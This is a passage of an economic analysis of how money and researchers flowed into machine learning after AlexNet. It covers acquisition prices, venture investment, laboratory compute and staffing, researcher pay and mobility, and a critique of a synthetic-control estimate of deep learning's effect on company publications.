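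Members of a team also received different amounts, which an average does not show. Metz reports that Hinton proposed to split the DNNresearch money equally, but his students insisted that he take 40%. That split would have given him $17.6 million and each student $13.2 million, before taxes and costs. At DeepMind, much of the money went to outside investors. The researchers were paid according to how much of the company they owned, which need not match what they contributed or what Google expected of them.

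An acquisition price also covers several years of work, but the buyer does not know in advance how many. Sutskever left Google at the end of 2015, after almost three years, and Krizhevsky left in 2017, after about four and a half. Hinton stayed for ten. They worked there for about 17 years in total, so Google paid about $2.6 million per year of employment, in addition to their salaries. If Hinton spent half his time at the university, the figure is about $3.6 million per year of full-time work. Both figures are still very high, but they are at most a quarter of the $14.7 million per person, and they would differ if any of the three had left earlier or later.

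Reported prices can also be wrong because they may include money that is paid only if staff stay. When General Motors bought Cruise, a self-driving car start-up with about 40 employees, in 2016, the press put the price at $1 billion or more. GM's accounts later showed that it had paid $581 million at closing. It had separately agreed to make further payments, which were closer to wages than to part of the purchase price, to employees if they stayed or met certain targets.

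Even an accurate price per researcher would apply to very few people, because companies bought the start-ups they thought most promising, and the table doesn't include those that nobody bought. Multiplying $8 million by the number of machine learning researchers would greatly overstate what the field was worth.

### Venture money, data centres and research spending

Private investment is the money that venture capital funds and other investors put into privately held companies. Stanford HAI's AI Index reports it each year for AI companies worldwide:

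| Year | Private investment in AI | Edition of the AI Index |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | About $5 billion | 2023 |
| 2021 | About $125 billion | 2023 |
| 2022 | $91.9 billion | 2023 |
| 2023 | $96.0 billion | 2024 |
| 2024 | $150.8 billion | 2025 |

The total rose 18-fold from 2013 to 2022, or by about 38% a year, faster than the 15 to 30% a year estimated above for the number of researchers between 2012 and 2019. In the United States, investment then rose from $109.1 billion in 2024 to $285.9 billion in 2025. Each edition revises the figures for earlier years as its data provider finds more deals or reclassifies companies. The 2024 edition raised the figure for 2022 from $91.9 billion to about $103 billion, which means investment fell by about 7% between 2022 and 2023, although the table shows a rise.

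The AI Index's private investment series is a poor measure of research spending, though a good indicator of investors' enthusiasm. It leaves out most of the events described so far. The AI Index counts Google's purchase of DeepMind as an acquisition, not as private investment, and Facebook paid for its laboratory from its own revenue, without outside investors. The series also includes start-ups that use existing AI methods to sell insurance or sort job applications but do no machine learning research.

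Investment totals can also misstate research spending because companies do not necessarily spend what they raise. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, according to iAfrica, about as much as all AI companies in the world raised in 2021. Its competitor Anthropic raised $65 billion a few months later, according to Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. It had paid for most of its activity from revenue. Treating the $141 billion as research spending would count money still in the bank and leave out research funded by revenue.

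Mowshowitz also finds that Anthropic had committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power. This is a promise to pay over several years, so adding it to the money already spent would be a mistake. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, describes a commitment by OpenAI to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

Data centre spending also needs careful counting, because a company that builds one pays for it over a year or two and then uses it for several years, while a company that rents computing power pays as it goes. According to *AI companies*, Epoch AI's database records the yearly expense and leaves out the upfront cost of construction. Without this rule, an analyst could count the same chips twice, first when Microsoft or Amazon buys them and again when an AI laboratory rents them.

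Amazon, Microsoft, Meta (formerly Facebook) and Google's parent, Alphabet, together invested around $400 billion in 2025, mostly in data centres. Little of that capacity was for research. Epoch AI concludes that most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to the leading AI laboratories. Computing power outside those laboratories runs such things as recommendation systems, advertising and cloud services for other businesses.

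Laboratories also use much of their own computing power to serve customers. Josh You, an analyst of AI companies' spending, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. About $5 billion went to research and development, including training new models, and $2 billion to running models for users. On this estimate, counting the whole computing bill as research would overstate research spending by 40%. The error could differ in other years, since the number of users and research may grow at different rates.

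### Pay offers and licensing deals since 2024

In 2024, large companies began hiring start-ups' staff and licensing their technology without buying the start-ups. In March, Microsoft agreed to pay about $650 million to Inflection, a laboratory with about 70 employees, and hired most of them, including two of its founders. Most of the payment was for a licence to use Inflection's models. In August, Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license technology from Character.AI, a chatbot company. Its two founders returned to Google, along with about 30 of its roughly 130 employees. In July 2025, Google made a similar deal worth $2.4 billion with Windsurf, a maker of programming tools.

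In such a deal, investors receive much of what a sale would have paid them, while the original company continues to exist with fewer people. The buyer gets the staff faster and may hope to avoid a merger review. However, Britain's competition authority decided in 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger, and then cleared the deal.

These arrangements make the spending harder to classify. A researcher who moves from Character.AI to Google does the same kind of work as one whose company Google buys, but the payment is recorded as a licence fee. A series that counts only acquisitions would show a fall in acqui-hires after 2024 even if companies were absorbing start-up teams faster than before. The licence also has some value of its own, so not all of the $2.7 billion was the cost of hiring 30 people.

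In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies labelled data to AI developers, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its AI work. At the same time, Zuckerberg was recruiting individuals from a list of the most talented AI researchers and engineers, which he had compiled over the preceding months. TLDR AI (2025) noted that journalists and recruits called it "The List".

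OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman was trying to keep those employees, so he had some reason to exaggerate. A Meta executive replied that only a few people in senior roles could get anything of that size. In the best-documented case, Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years from Meta, then accepted when it raised its offer to about $250 million.

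That is more than five times what Google paid for DNNresearch, and for one person instead of three. Google paid when it bought the company, whereas Deitke's package consisted largely of shares that he would receive over several years, so its final value depended on Meta's share price and on his staying. Like the auction price, the offer came from wealthy companies competing for a particular person, and few other researchers could have obtained it.

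### Staff at the leading laboratories

The leading laboratories have grown much faster than the field. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reported that Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 employees during 2023, and OpenAI from 375 to 770. Anthropic had roughly 5,000 by mid-2026, according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*. If both Anthropic figures are right, its staff about tripled each year from the end of 2023.

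Figures for the other laboratories are less certain. Market research firms estimated that in 2025 OpenAI had about 7,400 employees and Google DeepMind, which Google had by then merged with its other main AI laboratory, had about 6,700. Press reports implied that OpenAI had fewer than half the firms' figure. The firms do not publish their methods, so it is hard to tell which number is closer, but the difference is too large to be explained by a few months' hiring.

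Even accurate headcounts would not be directly comparable. OpenAI's staff include its lawyers, recruiters and salespeople, while Google may count people in those jobs outside DeepMind. Epoch AI warns of this problem in its database, and adds that some people who work on AI research at a large company may be outside its main AI division. Laboratories also differ in how much work they give to contractors.

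Job advertisements give a rough idea of what the new employees do. Epoch AI found growth in openings for technical staff who help customers use AI in their businesses. It also counted 21 openings at OpenAI for work on custom chips and none at Anthropic, which was not designing its own at the time. Such hiring increases headcount without necessarily adding to machine learning research. However, advertisements show only vacancies, so a long-established research team that isn't hiring would not appear in them.

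Anthropic's costs give some idea of how the balance between spending on staff and computing has changed. Hale (2026) reports in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* that each employee costs the company more than $100,000 a month, or at least $1.5 billion a quarter for 5,000 people. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, over six times as much. Even if it had 7,000 employees by then, computing would have cost more than four times as much as staff.

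AlexNet, by contrast, cost more in labour than in chips. Krizhevsky's two graphics cards cost about $500 each when new, and he spent about a year on the work, so even a graduate student's stipend would have been many times the cost of the cards.

Anthropic's computing costs have also risen faster than its headcount. It spent $433 million on computing in 2023, when it had around 190 employees on average, or about $2.3 million per employee. In late 2026 it was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year, or about $8 million per employee. Some of the increase pays for larger experiments and some for serving many more customers. If half of the 2026 spending served customers and none of the 2023 spending did, computing for research would have risen from $2.3 million to $4 million per employee.

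## Where did the researchers come from, and did the money buy more research or higher pay?

Anthropic could triple its staff in a year because other institutions had already trained the people it hired. The whole field could not grow that way, since a doctorate takes about five years. When companies suddenly want more researchers than exist, they first compete for those already trained.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people can do machine learning research, universities add 100 a year, and employers suddenly want 1,500. A year later there are only 1,100, so pay rises until employers want no more than that. If this takes an 80% rise, the wage bill almost doubles (1.1 × 1.8 = 1.98), but research labour grows by only a tenth. The higher pay also attracts students. Once enough of them have graduated, the number of researchers can reach 1,500, and pay may fall again.

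Some researchers arrive sooner, because doctoral students do research for years before they graduate, physicists and programmers can retrain, and a country can attract researchers from abroad. A physicist who retrains adds to the number of machine learning researchers worldwide, but a machine learning researcher who moves from Toronto to California adds only to the American total.

### Researchers in US employment records

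The share of AI researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (2026), the source of these figures, provides the best evidence on who moved where. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues matched people in a large database of scientific papers to US Census Bureau records of jobs and earnings from 2001 to 2021, and identified 42,000 AI researchers. They counted people as AI researchers, from their first paper onwards, if the field they had published in most was AI or one of six related fields, such as computer vision or mathematical optimisation.

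By contrast, *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), which inferred careers from publications, classified only 3% of 60,701 AI researchers as having spent their whole career in industry and 8% as having moved there from a university. Different samples probably explain some of the gap, but much of it must come from company researchers who stopped publishing, because they can still appear in job records.

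The employment records, by contrast, overstate research labour in companies, perhaps by a lot. "Industry" covers almost every employer except universities and colleges, including hospitals and banks, and people who give up research stay in the count. Someone who wrote one AI paper as a student and now maintains a bank's software is still counted as an AI researcher in industry.

Akcigit and colleagues also give rounded headcounts. The middle three periods are the safest to compare, because the first and last appear to cover fewer years.

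| Period | Industry | Universities | Total, counting each person once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2004 | 3,500 | 3,800 | 6,800 |
| 2005–2009 | 6,900 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| 2010–2014 | 12,000 | 8,200 | 19,000 |
| 2015–2019 | 20,000 | 11,000 | 29,000 |
| 2020–2021 | 22,500 | 12,000 | 34,000 |

Universities gained AI researchers throughout, so companies cannot have grown simply by depleting university staff. About 2.2% of academic AI researchers moved to industry each year around 2010, and 3.4% did by 2021. Among 11,000 academics, these rates would mean roughly 1,200 to 1,900 moves over five years. The number of researchers in industry rose by 8,000 between 2010–2014 and 2015–2019, so recorded moves out of universities account for less than a quarter of the increase. The rest were people from abroad, people who first published while working at a company, and students whose stipends do not appear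 in the job records.

The total rose by 58% between the first two full periods and by 53% between the next two, so by this measure the number of American AI researchers grew no faster after 2012 than before. This is surprising given how quickly NeurIPS attendance rose, but the definition of an AI researcher partly explains it. The definition includes fields that deep learning affected less, and people who switch into AI are counted only after a delay. A physicist with 20 papers on one subject, for example, would have to write more than 20 in a single AI field to be counted. But part of the boom at conferences also seems to have come from people who were already AI researchers by this broad definition.

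Immigrants accounted for more than half of the growth in AI researchers at US companies. The number rose from about 7,500 in 2001–2010 to 18,000 in 2011–2021, according to Akcigit and colleagues. Of the 10,500 added, about 4,300 were born in the United States, 2,300 in China and 1,200 in India. The records include where people were born but not where they trained. Many may have come as students and trained at American universities, and some would have done similar research if they had stayed in their home countries.

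### Professors and new doctorates

Companies competed hardest for senior researchers, who also trained everyone else. For *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2022), Gofman and Jin searched LinkedIn profiles for AI professors at North American universities who had taken a company job or founded a start-up. They found 211 between 2004 and 2018, rising from one in 2004 to 40 a year in 2017 and 2018. They checked four universities in detail and found that their sample included 71% of the AI professors there. If coverage was similar elsewhere, the true number was closer to 300.

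Seventy of the 211 kept a university post. Universities and companies can both count such people in their headcounts, even if they do no more research than before. Among the AI academics in the employment records, the share with a second job outside universities rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021. Both figures are probably too low, because the records leave out consulting fees.

The departing professors were few but influential. At universities that lost AI professors, those who left accounted for about 5% of AI professors' citations in the late 2000s and almost 19% in 2018. Gofman and Jin found that when more tenured professors left four to six years before a class graduated, mostly before its members had enrolled, that class founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. A one-standard-deviation rise in departures went with about 5% fewer founders and 20% less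 early funding. Departures in the three years before graduation, when students had already had some teaching from those professors, had no clear effect.

Gofman and Jin conclude that the students learned less. If so, hiring professors gave companies more research immediately but left universities less able to train new researchers. However, founding a company takes different skills from doing research, and the affected universities attracted as many doctoral students with prestigious AI fellowships as before.

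New PhD graduates add more to the number of researchers. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, estimate that about 4,000 people a year earn a PhD in computer science or electrical engineering in the United States, and that the number has been growing. Only some of these graduates work on machine learning. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu also traced 150,000 computer science researchers worldwide through online professional profiles. Among those with PhDs, the share working in industry three years after graduating rose from 39% for the class of 2005 to 53% for the class of 2020. The share at six large technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft) rose from 5% to 11%, while the share in tenure-track university jobs, which can lead to a permanent post, fell from 26% to 15%.

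The shift was larger among AI specialists. In North America, 21% of new AI PhDs went to industry in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. Figures like these come from surveys of university departments, and response rates to the main survey have ranged from 61% to 83%, according to Our World in Data's *Employer of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada*. Missing responses could shift the share by several percentage points in a given year, but they are very unlikely to have produced a rise of almost 50 points.

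A graduate who chooses a company over a university does not change the number of researchers, and may not do machine learning research at all. Baviskar, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI*, followed about 22,000 former students and postdocs of leading AI scientists who found work in the United States. They worked across many industries and were not concentrated in the largest technology companies. Firms that hired them became 8 to 13% more productive. Much of that gain presumably came from applying known methods to a firm's own business, which does not advance machine learning itself.

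### Researchers who changed topic

Many of the people who built deep learning after 2012 were already machine learning researchers. Bao and colleagues followed 5,359 researchers who had published between 2003 and 2012 at NeurIPS or ICML, the two leading machine learning conferences of the time. For each year, they used a language model to compare the text of a researcher's new papers with that of the earlier ones, and scored the similarity from 0 to 100.

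The most prolific researchers changed direction least. They had a reason to stay close to their earlier work, since researchers who did so tended to publish more. After 2012, however, their papers also tended to be cited less. A score ten points higher for closeness to earlier work was associated with about 0.28 more papers a year, but with a citation rank almost two percentile points lower among papers from the same conference and year. This difference in citations was close to zero until 2015 and then grew, so someone deciding in 2013 whether to retrain would have seen little sign of it.

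Many of these researchers stopped publishing at the two conferences, and the number who published there in a given year fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015. Part of that fall reflects how Bao and colleagues chose their sample. They selected people who had published by 2012, so anyone whose only paper appeared that year drops out the next. Those who left had mostly been less productive and less cited than those who stayed. Still, some of the newcomers at NeurIPS after 2012 must have replaced people who had left, so a count of new authors overstates the growth in research labour.

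### Pay, and how to deflate spending by wages

Pay rose far more at the top than in the middle. Akcigit and colleagues find that the earnings needed to be in the top 1% of AI researchers in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, after adjusting for inflation. In universities, the threshold rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap between industry and universities grew fivefold. Among scientists in all fields, it grew by 75%, so most of the change was specific to AI.

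Average real pay for AI researchers in universities fell by 22%, but professors' pay did not fall that much. The field's rapid growth lowered the average by increasing the share of doctoral students and part-time teachers, who earn less. The industry average is also distorted to some extent, because the median age of its AI researchers fell from 39 to 37. Average pay can therefore understate how much more an employer has to pay for the same kind of researcher.

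Dividing the growth in spending on researchers by the growth in their pay gives the growth in research labour. If spending rises tenfold and pay triples, research labour rises 3.3-fold (10 ÷ 3). Over ten years, spending would grow by 26% a year, pay by 12% and labour by 13%.

Whether the money appears to have bought more research or higher pay depends heavily on whose pay the analyst uses. The table applies the industry pay figures to a hypothetical tenfold rise in spending, with both adjusted for inflation.

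| Pay measure | Rise in real pay | Implied rise in research labour |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of the top 1%, 2001 to 2021 | 3.3-fold | 3.1-fold |
| Threshold of the top 10%, 2001 to 2021 | 2.2-fold | 4.6-fold |
| Average, 2001–2010 to 2011–2021 | 1.3-fold | 7.7-fold |

The top row is the closest match for a laboratory that hires only leading researchers. The average is better for all American companies together, and it gives a rough estimate of how much of the money went to more researchers and how much to higher pay. The number of AI researchers in industry rose 2.4-fold between the two decades and average pay rose 1.3-fold, so the wage bill rose about 3.1-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where the two contributions add up, headcount accounts for about three quarters of the increase and pay for about one quarter.

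Higher pay accounted for a larger share of the spending than these data show. Akcigit and colleagues' averages give very high salaries little weight, and their records leave out unexercised share options and later gains on shares. The data also stop in 2021, before the nine-figure pay packages of 2025. Even so, it is hard to argue that companies mainly bid up the pay of a fixed group of people in the decade after the DNNresearch auction, though that description fits the auction itself much better.

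Dividing spending growth by pay growth gives the growth in research labour only for the part of a budget spent on salaries. Suppose a laboratory's budget rises from $10 million to $100 million, with total salaries rising from $8 million to $40 million and the rest spent on computing. If pay per researcher triples, research labour has risen by two thirds (5 ÷ 3 = 1.67). Dividing the growth of the whole budget by pay growth would give 3.33, twice the correct figure. Spending on computing has risen thirtyfold, from $2 million to $60 million, and an analyst needs to adjust that separately for the falling price of computation.

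Deflating by top salaries may also remove a real gain, because higher pay can reflect more research per person. A researcher who directs experiments on 10,000 chips can produce more than one with two graphics cards, and a company may pay three times as much for that reason. This probably explains some of the higher pay, but a separate count of experiment compute already captures much of the gain. An analyst who adds both higher-quality labour and more chips to research input risks counting the same improvement twice.

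### What researchers produced after moving

Researchers who join companies publish much less. Akcigit and colleagues compared people who moved from a university to industry with people of the same age and field who moved between universities. Three years later, those in industry wrote about 65% fewer papers a year and obtained 530% more patents, relative to the comparison group. They also earned 63% more.

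The percentage rise in patents looks large because it starts from almost nothing. Before moving, these researchers wrote about 2.1 papers and obtained 0.06 patents a year. The percentages imply about 0.7 papers and 0.4 patents a year afterwards, or an average of about four fewer papers for each extra patent.

Miserocchi and colleagues find a similar drop. Five years after joining one of the six large companies, researchers published 57% fewer papers, and 46% fewer AI papers, than those who had taken tenure-track jobs. They estimate that about 1,050 AI papers a year are missing from the public record as a result. They acknowledge that this estimate could be too high if researchers published more than usual to get hired, or too low if their output would otherwise have kept rising.

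Fewer papers do not necessarily mean less research, because an unpublished improvement still helps the company's products. But nobody outside the company can build on it, and another company may spend months rediscovering it. The loss to the field is therefore between zero and the full drop in papers, depending on how quickly ideas spread as people change jobs.

It is less obvious why companies let their researchers publish, since competitors can learn from a paper both what the company has found and who found it. Wu (2023) argues in *Reveal or Conceal?* that an employer can exploit what it alone knows about its workers' ability, and that publication removes this advantage. Among more than 40,000 computer scientists with PhDs, Wu finds that those who published at a conference were twice as likely to move to a top technology company the next year as similar colleagues who had not.

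Having a paper accepted seems to cause some of these moves. Miserocchi and colleagues used records from ICLR, a deep learning conference founded in 2013 that makes its reviews and rejected papers public. They compared authors whose first submission was accepted with similar authors whose submission was rejected, giving most weight to rejected papers with comparable reviews. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six large companies by about three percentage points after one year and by five to seven points after two or three. The effect was strongest for students and postdocs.

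Publishing helps researchers get better jobs, so a researcher whose employer forbids it will want more money or go elsewhere. Ahmad (2022) similarly argues in *The Big Reveal* that companies disclose more when a tight labour market gives scientists more bargaining power. On this view, permission to publish was part of what companies offered researchers in the 2010s, and salaries alone understate the total.

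According to The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet, companies let the academics they hired in the mid-2010s continue to publish, but now share less because they are under pressure to make money from AI. The pay offers of 2025 suggest that leading researchers still had bargaining power, so the likelier reason for sharing less is that secrets had become more valuable.

### Did the added researchers contribute as much as the headcount suggests?

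Companies tended to hire people with strong records. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* finds that researchers who moved from universities to industry had published more and had more citations per paper than both those who stayed and those who had always worked at companies. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* finds that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to leave for industry, and that their research afterwards tended to be less novel and have less impact.

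Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, compared whole teams over 25 years and reached a more favourable view of industry. Papers from company teams were more likely to be highly cited and several times more likely to present a record-setting model. University teams were several times more likely to produce papers that combined ideas in unusual ways. These differences remained after Liang and colleagues controlled for subfield, team size, seniority and prestige.

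The two results on impact can both be right. A researcher's citations may fall after a move simply because hiring often follows an unusually good year, while company papers as a group do well because companies write up only their best work. Companies also have more computing power, which helps any team set records. Both studies find less novelty in industry, so that result is harder to dismiss.

Research topics also seem to have narrowed. Company researchers tend to specialise in deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and work less on other methods or on applications such as health. Miserocchi and colleagues find that people who joined the six large companies became more likely to produce highly cited AI papers and less likely to produce highly cited work in the rest of computer science. Bao and colleagues show that the topics of NeurIPS and ICML grew steadily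 more like those of ICLR, though each conference could still have covered as many topics as before.

Whether narrowing is a loss depends on the kind of progress wanted. If the aim is to reduce error on a standard task, having many people refine the same family of methods helps, at least until they start duplicating each other's work, which the duplication exponent in later calculations is meant to capture. Company work was not all refinement, since Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Narrowing mainly harms alternatives that might have proved useful later. Neural networks were such an alternative before 2012, and it was university researchers who kept working on them.

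Universities may now find that harder. Neil Thompson, a research scientist at MIT, told MIT Sloan that academics were being priced out of the field. A researcher who stays at a university and cannot afford the experiments is still included in the headcount, but contributes less to this kind of progress than an equally able colleague with more chips.

There is little direct evidence on how able the later entrants to the field were. A boom can attract people who care more about the salary than the subject, but it also attracts strong students who would otherwise have chosen physics or finance, and it is unclear which effect was larger. Newcomers had the advantage of having no earlier line of work to protect. Bao and colleagues find that long-standing teams were slower to change direction, and that after 2013 the researchers still publishing at the main conferences increasingly worked with new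 co-authors. A doctoral student who started in deep learning in 2014 may well have contributed more to it than an established researcher who had published mostly on other subjects.

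## How much of the surge did deep learning's early success cause?

Doctoral students who chose deep learning in 2014 knew about AlexNet, but they also knew that internet companies were hiring and paid well. Estimating how many of them AlexNet attracted requires estimating what they would have done without it. Some causes of the later growth were already at work before the ImageNet result at the end of September 2012.

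### What was already attracting people and money

Speech recognition researchers adopted deep learning before image recognition researchers did. From about 2009, research groups at Microsoft, Google and IBM used deep networks to identify the sounds in recorded speech, with help from Hinton's students. By the summer of 2012, Google was using one for voice search on Android phones. Google had also started a deep learning group, Google Brain, in 2011, according to *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of AI research that draws on 45 interviews.

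Google and Facebook had business reasons to invest in machine learning of any kind. Both earned their money from targeted advertising, held data on enormous numbers of users and owned the computers to process it. They could also afford research that might never pay off, since Google alone made more than $10 billion in profit in 2012. Other employers were creating jobs for "data scientists", and the number of computer science students in the United States had been rising since about 2008. Some of those students would have gone into machine learning even if AlexNet had lost.

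In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (2019), Cockburn, Henderson and Stern date a shift towards machine learning to 2009, three years before AlexNet. They used keywords to sort 95,840 AI publications into robotics, symbolic systems (programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules) and learning, which includes neural networks. After 2009, learning publications grew much faster than the other two groups.

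Most of that growth came from sciences other than computer science. Between 2004–2006 and 2013–2015, learning publications rose by 123% in medicine and 258% in neurology, but by only 18% in computer science. Researchers outside the United States wrote most of the additional papers at first, and about 86% of all the publications had a university author. The 2009 shift therefore mainly reflects scientists applying machine learning to their own subjects, and it does not show when companies began investing. Cockburn and colleagues also counted only journal articles and books, while machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences.

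These causes had not yet produced a boom, since NeurIPS attendance was growing by only about 11% a year. They may have mattered more once companies had a method worth investing in, because a company without Google's data and profits could not have responded to AlexNet as Google did.

### A comparison with the rest of computer science

To estimate the effect of the 2012 result, Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, compared 10 leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS, with 47 leading conferences in other areas of computer science, such as databases, cryptography and software engineering. Their data covered 171,394 papers from 2000 to 2019. For each conference and year, they counted the papers with at least one author from a given group, such as the 46 technology companies in the 2018 Fortune Global 500, which ranks the world's largest companies by revenue.

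A simple before-and-after comparison would credit AlexNet with everything that changed after 2012. Subtracting the change at other conferences would remove influences that affected all of computer science equally, but AI conferences may already have been on a different path. Ahmed and Wahed therefore used a synthetic control, a method that estimates what would have happened without an event from a weighted mix of unaffected cases. In the version they chose, a few hidden influences, such as companies' general interest in computing research, act on every conference, but more strongly on some than on others:

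Y = θD + βX + λf + α + η + ε

Y is the number of papers from one group at one conference in one year. D is 1 for AI conferences from 2012 onwards and 0 otherwise, so θ is the effect of the 2012 result. X is the total number of papers at the conference, and β is how many papers the group normally contributes for each additional paper there. f represents the hidden influences in that year, and λ is how strongly they affect the conference. α allows for lasting differences between conferences, η for changes common to all conferences in a year, and ε for random variation.

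The 47 control conferences show how the hidden influences changed from year to year, and each AI conference's record up to 2011 shows how strongly it responded to them. Combining the two gives a prediction of how many papers each AI conference would have had from 2012 onwards without the ImageNet result. The estimated effect is the actual number of papers minus this prediction.

Suppose that before 2012 an AI conference gained two company papers for every one that a typical control conference gained. If the typical control then gained five after 2012, the AI conference would have gained ten without AlexNet. If it started with 30, it would have reached 40. If it actually reached 90, the estimated effect is 50 papers.

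The table gives the average effects for 2012 to 2019, in papers per AI conference per year. The last column divides each paper among its authors and their employers, so a paper with one Google author and one university author counts as half a paper for each.

| Group | Papers with at least one author from the group | Papers divided among authors |
|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | +44 | +22 |
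| All companies | +47 | +26 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 | +18 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | No clear change | −6 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | No clear change | −6 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 | −12 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −6 | −7 |

The gain of 44 papers is large compared with these companies' average of 23 papers per conference per year across the whole sample. Without the ten biggest technology companies, the gain for all companies falls from 47 papers to 20, so those ten account for more than half of it. The university results depend somewhat on the ranking used. The gain for the top 50 is 40 papers with the QS world ranking and 19 with the US News ranking.

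The effect was also concentrated in the later years. The gap between actual and predicted company papers was small from 2012 to 2014, became much larger from 2016 and reached about 180 papers per conference in 2019. An average of 44 over eight years comes to about 350 papers, so roughly half of the total effect came in 2019, though this is approximate because some of the conferences meet only every other year. People who published in 2019 had seen seven years of progress since AlexNet, so most of the effect cannot be a reaction to AlexNet alone.

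### What the 44 papers include

The figure of 44 leaves out some of the company papers that deep learning's success produced. The equation adjusts for conference size, so it counts only company papers beyond the number expected at a conference of that size. For the technology companies, β is 0.069, so if deep learning made a conference grow by 1,000 papers, the model would attribute 69 more company papers to the conference's size and leave them out of the effect. The estimate is therefore better evidence of who wrote the papers at AI conferences than of how fast the field grew.

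The same adjustment applies to the losses. For universities ranked 201–300, β is 0.126, so the model would predict 126 more papers from them at a conference that grew by 1,000 papers. Subtracting the estimated loss of 14 leaves a gain of 112. These universities lost ground relative to others but may well have published more AI papers than in 2011.

The gains of companies and leading universities also overlap, because many papers had authors from both. About 21 of the additional papers per conference were collaborations between the technology companies and a top-50 university, so the two groups together gained about 64 papers per conference, rather than the 84 the table seems to imply. Papers by companies alone rose by only about eight per conference, while collaborations between companies and universities rose by 41.

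### Testing the assumptions

The estimate assumes that the 2012 result was a surprise. If companies had expected it and hired early, they would have published more papers before 2012, the predictions would start from too high a level, and the estimated effect would be too small. Ahmed and Wahed point out that the contest's organisers called the result unexpected, and that a 2009 paper had described deep networks as too slow for large applications. They also ran a placebo test that treated 2009 as the year of the event. Any effect over the next three years would have suggested that something else was already increasing the number of company papers, but they found none that they could distinguish from chance.

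However, the placebo test would have missed most of the early work on speech, because researchers usually present it at specialised speech conferences and none of the 57 venues is one. If Google and Microsoft would have expanded because of their own speech results even without the ImageNet contest, some of the 44 papers are an effect of deep learning's early success in general, and 44 is too high an estimate of the contest's effect.

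A second assumption is that the control conferences lost nobody to AI. If Google moved a researcher from databases to deep learning, AI conferences would gain papers and a control conference would lose some, so the gap between them would grow by more than the AI conferences gained. Ahmed and Wahed accept that their estimates for the later years may be too high for this reason.

The size of this error has a rough limit. If every additional company paper at the ten AI conferences had come from the 47 others, each of those would have lost about a fifth as many papers as each AI conference gained. A simple comparison of averages would then show a true gain of 37 papers as 44 or 45. The error would be larger if AI conferences respond more strongly to the hidden influences. Even if the error were small, such a shift would completely change the interpretation, because companies would have changed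 subject without doing more research overall.

Ahmed and Wahed answer that companies were publishing less research overall, so the rise in AI went against the trend. This is unconvincing because moving researchers into AI would also reduce publishing in other subjects. Their placebo test on two software engineering conferences is more useful. The number of company papers there stayed close to the prediction after 2012, so a large loss from that subject is unlikely. However, the test could not detect a loss that was equal across all the control conferences.

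Some control conferences probably gained from deep learning, such as those on robotics, computer graphics and web search, where researchers adopted neural networks. If this raised company papers at those conferences, the predictions for AI conferences are too high and the estimated effect is too low.

It is also uncertain how well paper counts measure the number of researchers. When a professor takes a part-time job at a company and keeps the university post, all of that professor's papers can be counted as company papers without any additional research, as with LeCun's papers after he joined Facebook. Ahmed and Wahed's second set of estimates divides papers among authors and employers, which reduces this problem and halves the effect, from 44 to 22. Secrecy and product work cause an error in the other direction, because researchers publish much less after moving to a company. A given number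 of company papers therefore probably represents more people than the same number of university papers.

The choice of companies may also make the effect look larger. The list of 46 dates from 2018 and includes Facebook, Alibaba and Tencent, which were all far too small for such a list in 2011. Companies that grew quickly after 2012 were more likely to be included, and they may have expanded their research for reasons unrelated to deep learning. Ahmed and Wahed addressed the same problem for universities by repeating the analysis with a 2011 ranking, which gave similar results, but they report no such check for companies.

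The estimate assumes that no other cause specific to AI began in 2012. The software engineering test helps rule out causes that affected all of computer science, such as the large profits of internet companies. It cannot rule out cheaper graphics chips, larger collections of photographs or new uses for voice assistants, all of which mattered more to AI than to databases. Any of these would make the estimated effect of early success too large.

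Computing power is the hardest of these causes to separate. Ahmed and Wahed regard it as part of the effect, because AlexNet demonstrated what graphics chips could do. They cite an OpenAI analysis, which found that training on these chips was uncommon before 2014, that researchers often used 10 to 100 of them between 2014 and 2016, and that specialised chips allowed much larger runs after that. This timeline fits the slow start and later rise of the gap in company papers. However, it is equally consistent with AlexNet having little lasting influence and companies publishing more because large experiments became practical.

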